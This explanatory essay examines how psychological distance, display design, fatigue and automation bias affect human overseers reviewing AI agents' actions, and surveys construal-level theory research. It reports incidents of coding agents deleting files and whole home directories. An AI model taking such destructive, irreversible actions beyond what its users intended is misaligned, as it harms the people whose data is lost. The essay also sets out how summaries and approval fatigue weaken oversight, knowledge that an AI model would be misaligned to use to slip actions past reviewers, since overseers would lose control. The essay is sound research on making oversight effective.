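# Psychological distance and how human overseers weigh harm when they review AI actions

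## What an overseer of AI sees, and what it means to underweight harm

In human oversight of artificial intelligence, people supervise an AI system and step in when it does harm or is about to. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns et al., 2024) defines it as supervision by at least one person, who typically has the authority to influence the system's actions or their effects. Overseers seldom meet the people a mistake would hurt. They work at a screen from a plan, a log, a summary or a request for permission. Psychologists have long asked whether people judge remote events differently from near ones. In AI oversight, the question is whether distance from the consequences leads overseers to give possible harm too little weight and to prefer getting the job done over caution.

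### Cleaning up a shared folder

Suppose a small company's shared folder of working files is full, and an employee asks a coding agent to clean it up. A coding agent is a program built on a language model that can run commands as well as write text. The agent picks 1,240 files to delete. The overseer, the person who approves, monitors, audits or can stop what the system does, might see one of three interfaces. The first lists every file with its location, date and owner. The second shows only the line "Remove stale temporary files (38 GB)". In the third, the agent already has standing permission, and a dashboard counter reads 1,240 actions completed, 0 errors. The deletion is the same in each case, but only the full list lets the overseer notice that one sub-folder holds the tax papers that the accountant opens every spring.

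Real clean-ups have gone wrong in a similar way. In February 2026, the venture capitalist Nick Davidov let Anthropic's agent Claude Cowork tidy his wife's computer. According to NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack*, it deleted a folder of more than 15,000 family photos, which Apple's support staff later helped to restore. The news site Futurism quotes the agent's explanation that its script had run a deletion command on what it took to be "a separate empty folder". If the agent had written a summary just before that step, the summary would presumably have mentioned an empty folder too, because an agent's summary repeats the agent's mistakes.

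Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files, from February 2024 to March 2026. In 207 of these, someone had suffered harm or demonstrated an attack. Deletions made up 39% of the operations involved. Among reports that made clear whether the owner could recover the data, 40% of the losses were partly or wholly permanent. People post about disasters, not uneventful sessions, so the figures can't be used to estimate how often agents delete the wrong thing.

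### When overseers step in, and what they look at

An overseer can act before a step, during the work or after it. The most familiar arrangement is approval before each step. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the company's coding agent, Claude Code, by default asked its user before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that, from August 2026, new sessions on most individual and team plans would instead send each action through an automated check. This leaves the human to review plans, results and the occasional blocked action. Some users work without any checks. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI on a handful of cases in which the model GPT-5.6 unexpectedly deleted files, most commonly when the user had given it full access without a sandbox (a closed-off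 working area) or automatic review.

Seventeen developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) described setting limits in advance, drafting plans with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result. They seldom watched live and gave most of their attention to reviewing afterwards, which is too late to correct an action that cannot be undone.

Overseers can also work at a greater distance from individual actions. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish real-time oversight from a systemic layer, where people look for trends over many cases, and a compliance layer, where people enforce rules and contracts. In their hospital example, a radiologist corrects one AI-written report, a safety officer follows error rates on a dashboard, and a compliance officer can use patients' reports to order the model to be retrained.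 The dashboard is better for detecting some harms. Unfair treatment of one group of patients may show up only across many cases, and a radiologist who reads every scan carefully could miss it.

An action's representation is what the overseer sees of it. Representations range from a raw log or recording, through a line-by-line comparison of old and new files, to a plan, a summary or a count. Software makers change how much detail they show as they revise their products. Tessl, a company that makes tools for coding agents, documented an update to Claude Code that replaced the names of the files the agent had read with a count and required a key press to see the details. Boris Cherny of Anthropic, who posts on a programmers' forum as bcherny, answered complaints by pointing to a "verbose" setting that restores the full file paths.

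The rawest view of an action is not always the most informative for the overseer. Zhong and colleagues point out that approval prompts show a command but not what it will do to the files. A request to run a set-up script looks routine, yet whoever approves it authorises anything the script contains. In one of their reports, an agent tried to delete a file named with a tilde (~), which is command-line shorthand for the user's home directory, and deleted the entire home directory. An overseer could have had the full command on the screen and still not have seen the danger.

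### Distance, abstraction and mediation

Psychological distance is how far something feels from oneself, here and now. *Climate Change From a Distance*, a paper on how people perceive global warming, describes four dimensions of this distance, which are when an event happens, where, to whom, and whether it happens at all. The accountant's lost papers are distant in time if nobody will want them until spring and distant in space if the office is abroad. They are socially distant if the overseer has never met the accountant, and distant in likelihood if the loss seems improbable. *From the perspective of the Construal Level Theory* adds that these dimensions influence one another and combine into a single impression of distance.

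Construal level is how abstractly a person thinks of something. At a high level, people think of its purpose and gist, and at a low level, of its details and means. *Abstract Mindsets Increase Believability of Spatially Distant Online Messages* gives the example of being environmentally friendly, which people can think of concretely as recycling and cycling to work, or abstractly as making the world a better place. "Free up space" is a high-level description of the clean-up, and "delete the folder named tax" is a low-level one. Construal-level theory holds that greater psychological distance makes people think more abstractly, and that this changes how they judge and choose.

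Abstraction is how someone describes or thinks of a thing, while remoteness is how far the overseer is from it. Either can easily change without the other. An overseer who shares a desk with the accountant may see only the counter, and one on another continent may see the whole list with the accountant's name beside each file. If an experiment changes both at once, its results cannot show which of them mattered. An abstract display also does not guarantee an abstract thought, since someone who once lost a thesis to a careless deletion may read "1,240 files" and picture the thesis.

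Mediation means dealing with people or events through a screen, a machine or another agent. Almost every overseer of AI works this way, so mediation itself cannot explain why one user of a tool is more cautious than another. It can still matter, because the agent does the deleting in the overseer's place and the screen determines which facts the overseer sees. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* calls developers "cognitively distant" from code that an agent has written, but the phrase there means that they do not know the code well, not that its consequences feel far away.

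### A rule for telling the causes apart

A little arithmetic helps here. Let *b* be the benefit of approving an action, *p* the chance that it does harm, *h* the size of the harm, and *w* the weight that the overseer gives to harm. The overseer approves when

*b* > *w* × *p* × *h*

A neutral overseer has *w* = 1 and counts a dollar of expected harm as a dollar. The rule is meant to help explain the idea, and it doesn't require overseers to do such sums in their heads. It leaves out harms that nobody can put a dollar value on, and it doesn't account for whether the person who gains is also the person who loses.

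Suppose the clean-up saves $40 of staff time but has a 1% chance of destroying something the company needs, which would cost $6,000 to rebuild. The expected harm is 0.01 × $6,000 = $60, which exceeds $40, so the neutral overseer refuses. An overseer approves only if *w* × $60 is less than $40, which requires a *w* below two thirds. Someone with a *w* of one half treats the expected harm as $30 and lets the agent go ahead. This overseer underweights harm, because they know about the possible harm but give it less influence on the decision than its likelihood and size warrant.

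If the neutral overseer instead sees the one-line summary, the words "stale temporary files" make an accident look unlikely, with a chance of perhaps 0.2%. Expected harm appears to be $12, and the overseer approves, although their concern for harm has not changed. A person would need a *w* above 3.3 ($40 divided by $12) to refuse based on this display, so even someone who counted every dollar of harm as three would approve. This is information loss, meaning that the display leaves out facts the overseer would need to see the harm, so urging overseers to take harm seriously will do little to fix it.

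Suppose instead that the summary links to the full list and the overseer does not open it. The overseer is as wrong about the risk as before, but this time could have corrected the belief by opening the link. The overseer put in too little inspection effort, meaning how much an overseer looks beyond what the display first shows. Developers' own reports suggest that this is common. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found that 47.7% of the practitioners who answered its questions on permission requests say they read the requests carefully, while 33.6% skim them and 31.8% check the file that the request names. Even among developers who said they carefully review most or all of an agent's code, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) found that 61% often approve at least one type of agent action without close review.

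Not looking at the list can be sensible when the time it takes is worth more than the expected gain. Assume that the list reveals for certain whether the folder holds anything needed. A neutral overseer who knows that the risk is 1% would refuse without looking and gain nothing. By looking first, this overseer can approve the 99 clean-ups in 100 that are safe, so looking is worth $39.60 on average, before subtracting the value of the time. An overseer who believes that the risk is 0.2% expects to gain $28 by approving at once and $39.92 by looking first, so looking is worth only $11.92 to them. A reassuring summary therefore hides the risk and also weakens the overseer's reason to check. Underweighting harm has a similar effect. At the true risk of 1%, looking would seem worth only $29.60 to an overseer with a *w* of one half.

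Each of these causes produces the same entry in the company's records, an approval. The company can't tell from a high approval rate which cause is at work, or even whether anything is wrong, since most requests may be harmless. To tell the causes apart, it needs evidence of what the overseer believed and what they opened.

| Cause of the approval | What the overseer believes about the risk | A test that would expose it | A remedy aimed at it |
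|---|---|---|---|
| Underweighting | Roughly the truth | State the odds and the damage outright, and see whether the overseer still approves | Incentives, or a fixed threshold for refusal |
| Information loss | Too low, with nothing in reach to correct it | Supply the missing facts, and see whether the decision changes | A display of who and what the action affects |
| Low inspection effort | Too low, with the facts in reach | Record what the overseer opens and for how long | Fewer requests, and checks that take less time |

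Gaube and colleagues draw a similar scheme from research on how people detect signals. They argue that successful monitoring requires that the relevant information be available, that overseers detect it and that they interpret it correctly. A failure of availability is information loss. Detection is broader than inspection effort, because people can look hard at a badly designed screen and still miss the cue. Interpretation includes both honest misjudgement of the odds and the weight a person gives them. Sterz and colleagues set broader requirements for an effective overseer, who must have the power to change the outcome, adequate knowledge of the situation, self-control and intentions that fit the role. Underweighting harm is closest to a failure of intentions, though a person may do it without ill will and without noticing.

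The terms of the rule may also depend on one another. Likelihood is one of the four dimensions of psychological distance, so if the theory is right, a display that makes harm look improbable could also make it feel distant, lowering *w* as well as *p*. An experimenter who wants to measure *w* has to hold the stated odds fixed.

### Other reasons for a hasty yes

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. An overseer with this bias might read the word "tax" in the list and still trust the agent's label, "temporary", or might never open the list. Sterz and colleagues note that the habit is partly rational, since it makes sense to attend to other work when a system is reliable, but that a long run without accidents can then make overseers careless. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the EU's AI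 Act calls for overseers of high-risk systems to remain aware of the tendency and to be able to override or stop the system. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act focuses on the firms that provide the systems and does not deal adequately with design and context, which also cause the bias.

Fatigue makes overseers inspect actions less carefully. In a study that Anthropic ran to support changing its default, paid testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. If reviewers tire like this, referring more actions to them can make a policy less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) shows this in a model, without human subjects. Pressure from an employer can lead to similar behavior. Rewarding quick acceptance raises *b* for the overseer, who may then approve an action with full knowledge of the risk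 and a *w* of 1.

Overseers who share responsibility may each rely on the other to check. Gaube and colleagues found this risk between two formally appointed overseers when they tried out their framework on a hiring system and wrote down who decided what. For remote biometric identification, the AI Act nonetheless bars anyone from acting on a match until at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it, although the law can waive this for police and border authorities. Separate checks matter because a second reviewer who sees only that the first has approved has little reason to open the file.

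## What theories of psychological distance predict about caution

Tired or overtrusting overseers may approve a harmful action whether the people affected are near or far away. For distance itself to make overseers less careful, it has to affect how they weigh harm. The best-known proposal for how this happens is construal-level theory. Trope and Liberman developed the theory mainly for events at different times in *Temporal Construal* (2003), then argued in *Construal-level theory of psychological distance* (2010) that distance in space, social distance and unlikelihood affect people in similar ways. The theory gives a reason to expect remote overseers to favour efficiency over caution, but changing one assumption gives an equally good reason to expect them to favour caution over efficiency.

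### From distance to abstraction to choice

Details of a far-off event tend to arrive late, and people can often put off deciding until then, so they get used to thinking about remote events in terms of general knowledge and goals. Trope and Liberman suggest that this habit persists even when the details are already available. The theory therefore predicts that an overseer with the full file list on the screen will still think about the clean-up more abstractly if it concerns a distant office.

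The more an event's meaning would change without a feature, the higher the level that feature belongs to. When an agent deletes the files in a shared folder, the day is a low-level feature because the job would be the same on Tuesday as on Monday, whereas the deletion is a high-level feature because copying the files to a backup would be a different job.

Liberman and Trope (1998) tested the link between distance and abstraction by asking people to imagine doing something either tomorrow or next year. People who pictured themselves reading a science fiction book next year more often described its purpose, such as "broadening my horizons", while those who pictured tomorrow more often described the mechanics, such as "flipping pages". In a second part, participants chose between two descriptions of each of 19 activities, such as "securing the house" or "putting a key in the lock" for locking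 a door. They again chose the purpose more often for the later date. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025) reported in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* that when 78 laboratories tried to replicate such effects, the difference on this second test fell from a Cohen's d of 0.92 to 0.08.

According to the theory, people value an option differently when they think of its gist than when they think of its details, and distance gives more weight to the gist and less to the details. Trope and Liberman give the example of "helping another person", which sounds better than handing a homeless stranger a dollar on the subway at night. This act should therefore appeal more when it is further off, while an option whose details are more attractive than its gist should appeal less.

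### Why a distant overseer might favour efficiency

Trope and Liberman distinguish an option's desirability, the value of the end result, from its feasibility, how easy it is to get there. Liberman and Trope (1998) offered students at Tel Aviv University a choice of course assignments that varied in difficulty (the readings were in Hebrew, the students' native language, or in English) and in interest (the topic was, for instance, romantic love or the history of social psychology). Each student chose one assignment to begin at once and another to begin nine weeks later, with a week to finish each. Students gave up interest for ease when choosing the immediate assignment and did the opposite for the later one.

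In another of their studies, people said how many hours they would spend on various activities in a given week. Plans for the following week totaled 67.5 hours, and plans for a week one year away totaled 81.5. For the near week, people who planned more academic work planned less of other things (a correlation of −0.42). For the distant week, there was no such trade-off (0.09).

The agent can easily delete the tax papers in the folder even if this harms the accountant, so the harm is not a matter of feasibility, and we can't conclude on that basis that distant overseers will neglect it. The experiments bear more directly on inspection effort. A manager who writes a review policy in January for a system that arrives in June should, on this theory, think mostly about how valuable careful review is and promise that staff will read every file list. When the requests start to arrive, the hours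 of reading are near and weigh more. *Desirability or Feasibility* (2012) proposes that people focus more on desirability when they decide for others than when they decide for themselves, which is a reason to expect something similar from overseers who act on behalf of an employer.

People who take on too much may believe that distant tasks are easy, or they may know that the tasks are hard but give the difficulty little weight. Trope and Liberman think underweighting may explain some overoptimistic plans, because people keep overcommitting after experience has taught them how long things take. That would be puzzling if they only needed to correct a belief. The rule for approving an action makes the same distinction with *w* and *p*.

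An overseer reviewing an AI's action is likely to weigh arguments for and against it. In *The Pros and Cons of Temporally Near and Distant Action* (2004), Eyal, Liberman and colleagues first found that people consider the arguments for an action whether or not there are arguments against it, but consider the arguments against it only if the arguments for it are strong enough. They concluded that pros belong to a higher level of construal than cons, and predicted that pros would come to mind more readily for distant events. In five further studies, participants thought of more pros and fewer cons when a new exam procedure, a public policy, or a personal or interpersonal behaviour was further in the future.

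An overseer who thinks this way about a remote folder would first consider the 38 GB of space and then think of few reasons to refuse. This is not necessarily underweighting, because if the tax papers never come to mind, the overseer's estimate of the risk is too low and *w* may still be 1. The prediction also depends on which action the overseer is considering. An overseer deciding whether to approve the deletion would count the free space as a pro and the lost papers as a con. If the decision is whether to halt the agent, saving the papers is the pro and the delay is the con, so distance should make the overseer more willing to intervene.

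Gambles test weight more cleanly because the experimenter can state the odds. Sagristano, Trope and Liberman (2002) showed people 20 gambles that combined five chances of winning, from 10% to 90%, with four average payouts, from $4 to $10. At an average payout of $8, for example, a 10% chance would pay $80 and a 90% chance about $8.89. People said how much they would bid to play each gamble that day or two months later. They bid most for likely, small prizes when they would play that day, and most for unlikely, large prizes when they would play in two months.

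Those bids were hypothetical, but Savadori and Mittone, in *Temporal Distance Reduces the Attractiveness of P-bets Compared to $-bets*, found the same shift with real money. They let 84 students choose between a 60% chance of €14 and a 2% chance of €400, which are worth about the same on average. Students who would play a month later chose the long shot more often than those who would play at the end of the session. With another 200 students, the shift was not significant at a two-week delay but was at three months, and at six months most students preferred the long shot. Nisan and Minkowich (1973), however, had found that people took more risk on immediate gambles than on those a week away.

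None of these students could lose anything, so it is hard to know how the result applies to harm. If the overseer thinks of the disk space as the prize and of an accident as a chance of missing it, distance should make the overseer bolder. But losing the company's records is also a large outcome. If distance draws attention to the size of outcomes and away from their odds, it should lead the overseer to focus on the $6,000, pay little attention to the 1%, and refuse.

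A fourth line of research concerns the difference between seeking gains and avoiding losses. In *Regulatory Focus and Strategic Inclinations*, Crowe and Higgins distinguish a promotion focus, which is a concern with advancement and accomplishment, from a prevention focus, which is a concern with security, safety and responsibility. People with a promotion focus try to avoid missing opportunities, so an overseer with that focus would worry about refusing a harmless clean-up. Pennington and Roese (2003) asked people about their own goals and found that the balance between the two concerns shifted with time. But Mogilner, Aaker and Pennington (2008) write in *Time Will Tell* that people close to an event did not report a pronounced prevention focus, and they looked for one in reactions to products instead.

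In the first experiment by Mogilner and colleagues, 131 students at the University of Chicago imagined buying a car in either two days or a month. They read a dealer's message that promised either good things, such as "loads of extra features", or the avoidance of bad ones, such as "skimping on features". Students two days from the purchase preferred the message about avoiding losses (5.41 against 4.76 on a seven-point scale), while those a month away preferred the message about gains (5.63 against 4.87). Mogilner and colleagues attribute the near preference to the pain that buyers expect from failing to reach their own goal. For an overseer with a deadline, that failure could be an unfinished clean-up as easily as a lost tax file, so nearness might not favour the accountant.

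In four experiments, Steinhart, a consumer researcher, found that distance made people think more abstractly when they had a prevention focus but less abstractly when they had a promotion focus. If this is right, a safety-minded reviewer and one focused on output will respond differently to the same distance.

All of these studies varied distance in time, and most moved an option's costs and benefits together to a later date. In the clean-up, only the cost is delayed, since the company gets its disk space today but won't miss the papers until next spring. A person who cares less about later events would approve the clean-up even if they were thinking no more abstractly than usual.

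### Why the same theory can predict more caution

The theory predicts that people give more weight to the gist of an action when it is more distant, whether the gist is good or bad. Trope and Liberman note that "cheating" sounds worse than peeking at a neighbour's exam to compare answers, and they predict that the act will seem worse when it is more distant. By the same reasoning, an overseer who thinks of the agent's deletion as "destroying the company's records" should object to it more than one who thinks of it as running a command on 1,240 items. Later experiments on moral judgments have produced conflicting results.

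Abstract thinking may also help people resist temptation. Fujita and colleagues (2006) described self-control as acting on the central features of a situation instead of its incidental ones. In six experiments, they found that leading people to think abstractly rather than concretely weakened their preference for immediate rewards, improved their physical endurance and made temptations less appealing. Yi, Stuppy-Sullivan and colleagues (2017), in *Impact of construal level manipulations on delay discounting*, also found that people discounted later rewards less after thinking abstractly. *Construing Morality at High versus Low Levels Induces Better Self-control* reports that thinking about morality abstractly led to moral acts.

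An overseer is tempted to click "approve" and get back to work. One who thinks about why the company requires approval may be better able to resist. An overseer who thinks abstractly should also be more patient, and so give more weight to what happens to the accountant in spring.

Which prediction applies depends on what the overseer thinks the task is for. Trope and Liberman (2000) found that the goal of a task can change the effect of delay. They told some participants that the goal of watching student films was to learn about a topic, and others that it was to get into a good mood. Some films were informative but not funny, and others were funny but uninformative. Delay increased the preference for the informative film in the first group and for the funny one in the second.

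In another of their studies, people chose between activities that combined a main task with an unrelated filler task during the breaks, such as judging cartoons and checking number lists in between. People preferred an interesting main task with a boring filler to the reverse, and this preference was much stronger when the activity was weeks away. A permission request resembles the filler for a developer building software, while checking for harm is an auditor's main task. The theory therefore predicts that distance will make the developer more careless and the auditor more careful, even if they see the same request.

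Personal standards could, however, lead someone thinking abstractly to consider harm that the job description leaves out. Freitas, Langsam and colleagues (2008) studied how people come to consider matters outside the main purpose of an activity. They note that one of the most abstract aims people have is "being the kind of person each of us aspires to be". A developer who aspires to be careful with other people's work may therefore think about the accountant even though the job is to free up space.

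### The clean-up with two different goals

In the clean-up case, approval saves $40 and has an expected harm of $60. Suppose distance raises the weight on whatever the overseer sees as the point of the task to 1.25 and lowers the weight on everything else to 0.75. These figures are invented and only show which way the decision would move.

If the overseer's goal is to free up space, the saving feels like 1.25 × $40 = $50 and the harm like 0.75 × $60 = $45, so the overseer approves. If the goal is to protect the company's records, the saving feels like 0.75 × $40 = $30 and the harm like 1.25 × $60 = $75, so the overseer refuses more firmly than a neutral one would. In the approval rule, *w* is the weight on harm divided by the weight on the benefit. The goal of freeing up space lowers *w* to 0.6, below the two-thirds threshold for approval, and the goal of protecting records raises it to about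 1.67.

Even the overseer who wants to protect the records approves the action when they see only the one-line summary, because the apparent harm of $12 feels like $15 and the saving feels like $30.

Few real jobs have a single goal. An employer who asks someone to free up space without losing anything important has made avoiding harm part of the goal. The wording of the request may also influence what the overseer takes the goal to be, since "Remove stale temporary files (38 GB)" mentions only space. Researchers need to decide which consideration is central before the experiment, because deciding afterwards would let them make the theory fit almost any result.

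The studies of pros and cons suggest a way to test whether overseers treat harm as secondary. Researchers could ask them whether they want to know about possible losses even when the benefit of an action is trivial, and whether they want to know about the benefit even when serious loss is certain. If their interest in the losses depends on the benefit but not the other way round, harm is secondary for them, and distance should make them less cautious. If instead their interest in the benefit depends on the losses, distance should make them more cautious.

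### Explanations that do not depend on abstraction

The psychologist Paul Slovic explains neglect of distant harm by a lack of feeling. He and others proposed that people often judge risks with an affect heuristic. In Savadori and Mittone's summary, thinking of something brings up images that carry good or bad feelings. If the feelings are good, people judge the risk to be low and the benefit high, and if they are bad, the reverse. Slovic also argues that feelings do not grow in proportion to the number of people harmed, which he calls psychic numbing. Someone who sees a counter go from 10 deleted files to 1,000 may hardly feel any different, though the expected damage is perhaps a hundred times larger.

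This account predicts that overseers will be careless about harm they cannot picture, however near it is. An overseer 5,000 miles away who receives a photograph of the accountant's ruined spring may be careful, while one who shares a desk with the accountant but reads only a count may feel nothing. A benefit such as "38 GB freed" is not very moving either, so loss of feeling makes an overseer less cautious only if it weakens their response to the harm more than their response to the benefit.

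Trope and Liberman report that people discount later losses less steeply than later gains, and that research on money has found little support for an older theory of conflict, which held that bad outcomes lose influence with distance faster than good ones. On that theory, people invite houseguests months ahead and regret it the week before because the inconvenience of having guests fades faster with distance than the pleasure of their company. The theory would directly predict that overseers approve AI actions hastily when the consequences are distant.

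Savadori and Mittone compared the predictions of construal-level theory and loss of feeling. Under construal-level theory, distance makes the prize more important, so a delay should make people feel better about the 2% chance of €400. If distance only dulls feelings, a delay should make them feel worse about the safe bet and no better about the 2% chance. In a hypothetical version with 107 participants, feelings about the safe bet became less positive when the game was three months away, while feelings about the 2% chance did not change significantly, which favours loss of feeling. However, participants also judged the €400 prize less positively at a distance, which the researchers could not explain.

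They then asked 629 people to choose between the bets, again hypothetically. In the standard presentation, the odds of choosing the safe bet were 2.48 times as high for a game now as for one six months away. This ratio fell to 2.07 when the researchers added a picture of the prize money, and to 1.88 when they added a pie chart of the chances. The differences between presentations were not statistically significant, so the experiment only weakly supports the idea that making the odds easier to see reduces the effect of distance.

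Albert Bandura's theory of moral disengagement describes how people who hold moral standards avoid applying them to their own conduct. Most people feel guilty when they harm others, and expecting that guilt usually restrains them. Bandura described several ways people switch off this restraint. For example, they can give a harmful act a harmless name, say that someone else was responsible, ignore or play down the consequences, blame the victims, or regard them as less than human.

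An agent that deletes files gives the overseer several of these excuses at once. The agent chose the files and called them "stale", and the accountant could not complain. Distance also plays a role in this account, because Bandura recognised that people find it easier to cause suffering they do not see. The account's distinctive prediction is that caution should increase, even with the same distance and display, if the system records the overseer as responsible for the decision and the overseer has to describe in plain words what will be deleted.

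In *Drones, information technology, and distance*, Mark Coeckelbergh (2013) traces the problem to what technology lets people know about each other. He starts from Aristotle's view that people are responsible for an act only if nobody forces them to do it and they know what they are doing. The crew that bombed Hiroshima saw a flash and a cloud and felt the shock wave, but did not see the people burning. Two people in a fist fight, by contrast, can see each other's faces and pain, which makes it harder for either to kill. In Coeckelbergh's history of weapons, each step from thrown stones to guided missiles has removed more of this knowledge, and with it a barrier to killing.

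He argues that drones are a partial exception to this trend. Their crews spend most of their time watching people through cameras and may come to imagine those people's lives, which he calls "empathic bridging". This makes killing harder than the physical distance suggests, though it does not generally stop crews from killing. His evidence consists largely of media interviews with drone pilots and other military personnel, so it shows that such responses occur but not how often.

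On this view, a camera can bring an overseer morally closer to people thousands of miles away, and a dashboard can distance the overseer from colleagues in the same building. Coeckelbergh is largely describing information loss, but he also claims that some information, such as the sight of a face, restrains people in a way that an accurate casualty figure may not.

### Observations that would tell the explanations apart

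These explanations are hard to separate in ordinary work, because an overseer who is far from the people affected usually also sees less of them, feels less about them and shares the decision with a machine. Experimenters can change one of these factors at a time. If they change only physical distance, the effect need not grow evenly with each mile under construal-level theory. Maglio, Trope and Liberman (2012) describe how people become less sensitive to a given span of time the further away it is, so a day's wait matters more tomorrow than a year from now. If distance in space works the same way, moving the accountant from the next room to the next city should matter more than adding a thousand miles to an already long distance.

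| What the experimenter changes | Construal-level theory | Loss of feeling | Moral disengagement | Moral distance through technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miles to the people affected, with the same screen | Caution rises or falls depending on the overseer's goal, with most of the change over the first miles | No change if the harm is equally vivid | No change if responsibility is equally clear | No change |
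| A recording of the people affected replaces a count, at the same distance | Thinking becomes more concrete, so the overseer's main goal has less influence | More caution | More caution, because the consequences are harder to ignore | More caution, because the overseer sees faces |
| A notice that the overseer, and not the agent, is responsible | No change | No change | More caution | Little change |
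| The stated goal, from saving space to protecting records | The effect of distance reverses | Any added caution is the same near and far | Any added caution is the same near and far | Any added caution is the same near and far |

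## Tests of whether distance makes people think more abstractly

Construal-level theory can predict that distance will make an overseer more careless or more careful, depending on the overseer's goal, but both predictions assume that distance makes people think more abstractly. If an overseer pictures a deletion in a distant office as concretely as one in a nearby office, the theory gives no reason for the two decisions to differ. By 2015, more than a hundred experiments had tested whether distance makes thinking more abstract, and on average they supported the claim. Larger studies since then have mostly found a much smaller effect or none, though the theory's defenders dispute the quality of the largest study.

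### The Behavior Identification Form

Researchers most often measure abstract thinking with the Behavior Identification Form, a questionnaire that Vallacher and Wegner published in 1989. It lists 25 everyday activities with two descriptions of each, and people choose the one they prefer. For "making a list", the choices are "getting organized", which gives the purpose and counts as abstract, and "writing things down", which gives the means and counts as concrete. A person's score is the number of abstract descriptions they choose.

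The form captures only one aspect of abstraction. According to the theory, distance also leads people to sort things into broader categories and to focus on the whole rather than its parts, and a choice between two phrases can't show either effect. But scores on the form do change when people deliberately change how they think. Before the replication by Calderon and colleagues, its lead researchers tested five measures on a computer by telling people to imagine events in abstract or concrete terms. Only the form worked as intended, with a Cohen's d of 1.42.

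If scores follow a bell curve, d determines how often a randomly chosen person from the distant group will score higher than a randomly chosen person from the near group. If distance has no effect, this happens half the time. Liberman and Trope's original experiment, which compared next year with tomorrow and had 32 participants, found a d of 0.92, which corresponds to about 74% of the time. A d of 0.08 corresponds to about 52%.

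### The early studies and the missing ones

*The Effects of Psychological Distance on Abstraction* (Soderberg, Callahan and colleagues, 2015) combined 310 measured effects of distance on abstraction from 125 studies. The average effect was 0.475 standard deviations, which means that a randomly chosen person in the more distant condition would think more abstractly than a randomly chosen person in the nearer one about 63% of the time. Researchers who had trained with Trope or Liberman found effects of about the same size (0.469) as independent laboratories did (0.482), so the result did not depend on ties to the theory's founders.

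An average like this will be too high if researchers and journals tend not to publish disappointing results. Soderberg and colleagues checked for this by plotting each study's effect against its precision. The results of small studies vary more by chance, but they should scatter evenly around the average if none are missing. Too few of the small studies showed weak effects. A standard correction, called trim and fill, adds hypothetical missing studies until the plot is symmetrical. It added 39 and lowered the average to 0.299. Soderberg and colleagues still stood by their original figure, partly because unreliable questionnaires would have made the effect look smaller than it is. They said they could not tell which of the two errors was larger.

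Maier, Bartoš and colleagues reanalysed the same data with newer methods in *Publication bias in research on construal level theory* (2024). According to Calderon and colleagues' summary, the corrected effect was close to zero, and researchers in the field had reported positive results far more often than would be expected from studies of that size. In *Construal Level Theory is Bullshit* (2022), Schimmack reported a similar excess of significant results in the published work of the theory's inventor.

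The newer correction has critics too. *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth*, a post on Replication Index, which also published Schimmack's critique, explains that the method averages over several models, one of which assumes the effect is exactly zero. This can pull the estimate down even when a real effect exists, so a result near zero is not enough to show that distance has no effect. Corrected estimates ranged from 0.3 to about zero, so reanalyzing the old data could not settle the question.

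### The 78-laboratory replication

Calderon and colleagues collected new data for a registered report, a format in which reviewers assess the plan before the researchers know the results. The journal version appeared in April 2026.

The replicators looked for experiments to repeat that had changed a single kind of distance and measured abstraction directly. Of 106 candidates, they dropped those that used measures that had failed pretests, had serious design problems or practical obstacles, or were unpublished or unavailable. They also dropped experiments that others had already failed to replicate or whose original results had not fully supported the theory. If anything, dropping these made the selection more favourable to the theory.

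Several experiments on time qualified, and the team chose Liberman and Trope's because it had been so influential. The only experiment on space that qualified was by Fujita and colleagues (2006), in which 68 students in New York imagined moving to a home near New York or near Los Angeles. No experiment on social distance or likelihood qualified, so the team adapted the time and space designs to test them.

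The four experiments included 11,775 people from 27 countries and regions, each of whom took part in only one. Their average age was 21.6, and most were women. Everyone chose between descriptions from the form while imagining the activities as near or distant. In the social version, a 24-year-old British woman might imagine the activities of either Hannah, who is 26 and has a similar education and some of the same interests, or Paul, who is 44 and has a very different education and none of her interests.

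| Distance | Near version | Distant version | Original d | Replication d (95% interval) | Average abstract choices, near and distant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Doing the activities tomorrow | Doing them next year | 0.92 | 0.08 (0.003 to 0.16) | 9.09 and 9.41 out of 19 |
| Space | A new home just outside the participant's own city | A new home just outside a faraway city in the same country | 0.55 | 0.04 (−0.03 to 0.11) | 8.31 and 8.41 out of 13 |
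| Social | Someone of similar age and the same gender, with much in common | Someone 20 years older or younger and of another gender, with little in common | No suitable original | −0.27 (−0.34 to −0.19) | 10.60 and 9.28 out of 25 |
| Likelihood | A 95% chance that a friend will need help moving | A 5% chance | No suitable original | 0.03 (−0.05 to 0.11) | 4.53 and 4.62 out of 9 |

Only distance in time had an effect in the predicted direction that was distinguishable from zero, and it added about a third of an abstract choice out of 19. It also varied by activity, with five showing the predicted effect and five showing the reverse.

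The four results varied between laboratories no more than chance would produce. If distance had a strong effect in some countries and none in others, or in the laboratory but not online, the differences should have been larger. The typical earlier experiment had about 70 participants, which gave it roughly a 5% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one for time. An 80% chance would require almost 5,000 participants.

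In the test of social distance, people described similar others more abstractly than dissimilar ones, contrary to the theory's prediction, but the effect fell to 0.006, effectively zero, once the researchers allowed for how pleasant the descriptions sounded. A reviewer had warned that the form's abstract descriptions might also be more flattering, so the team asked about 300 people to compare the two descriptions of each activity. They rated the abstract ones as more positive (d = 0.75). A participant who says that Hannah greets people by "showing friendliness" and that Paul does it by "saying hello" may therefore just like Hannah better.

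For activities whose two descriptions sounded equally pleasant, the estimated effect of time rose in the theory's favour from 0.08 to 0.12, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.19. Time probably does affect answers on the form, but by much less than the original experiment suggested.

### The defenders' objections

The theory's defenders responded in the same journal with *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*. They argue that many participants were inattentive, that some were not tested in their native language, and that some translations changed the meaning of the materials. They also say the manipulations of distance were confusing, weak or mixed up with how pleasant the descriptions sounded.

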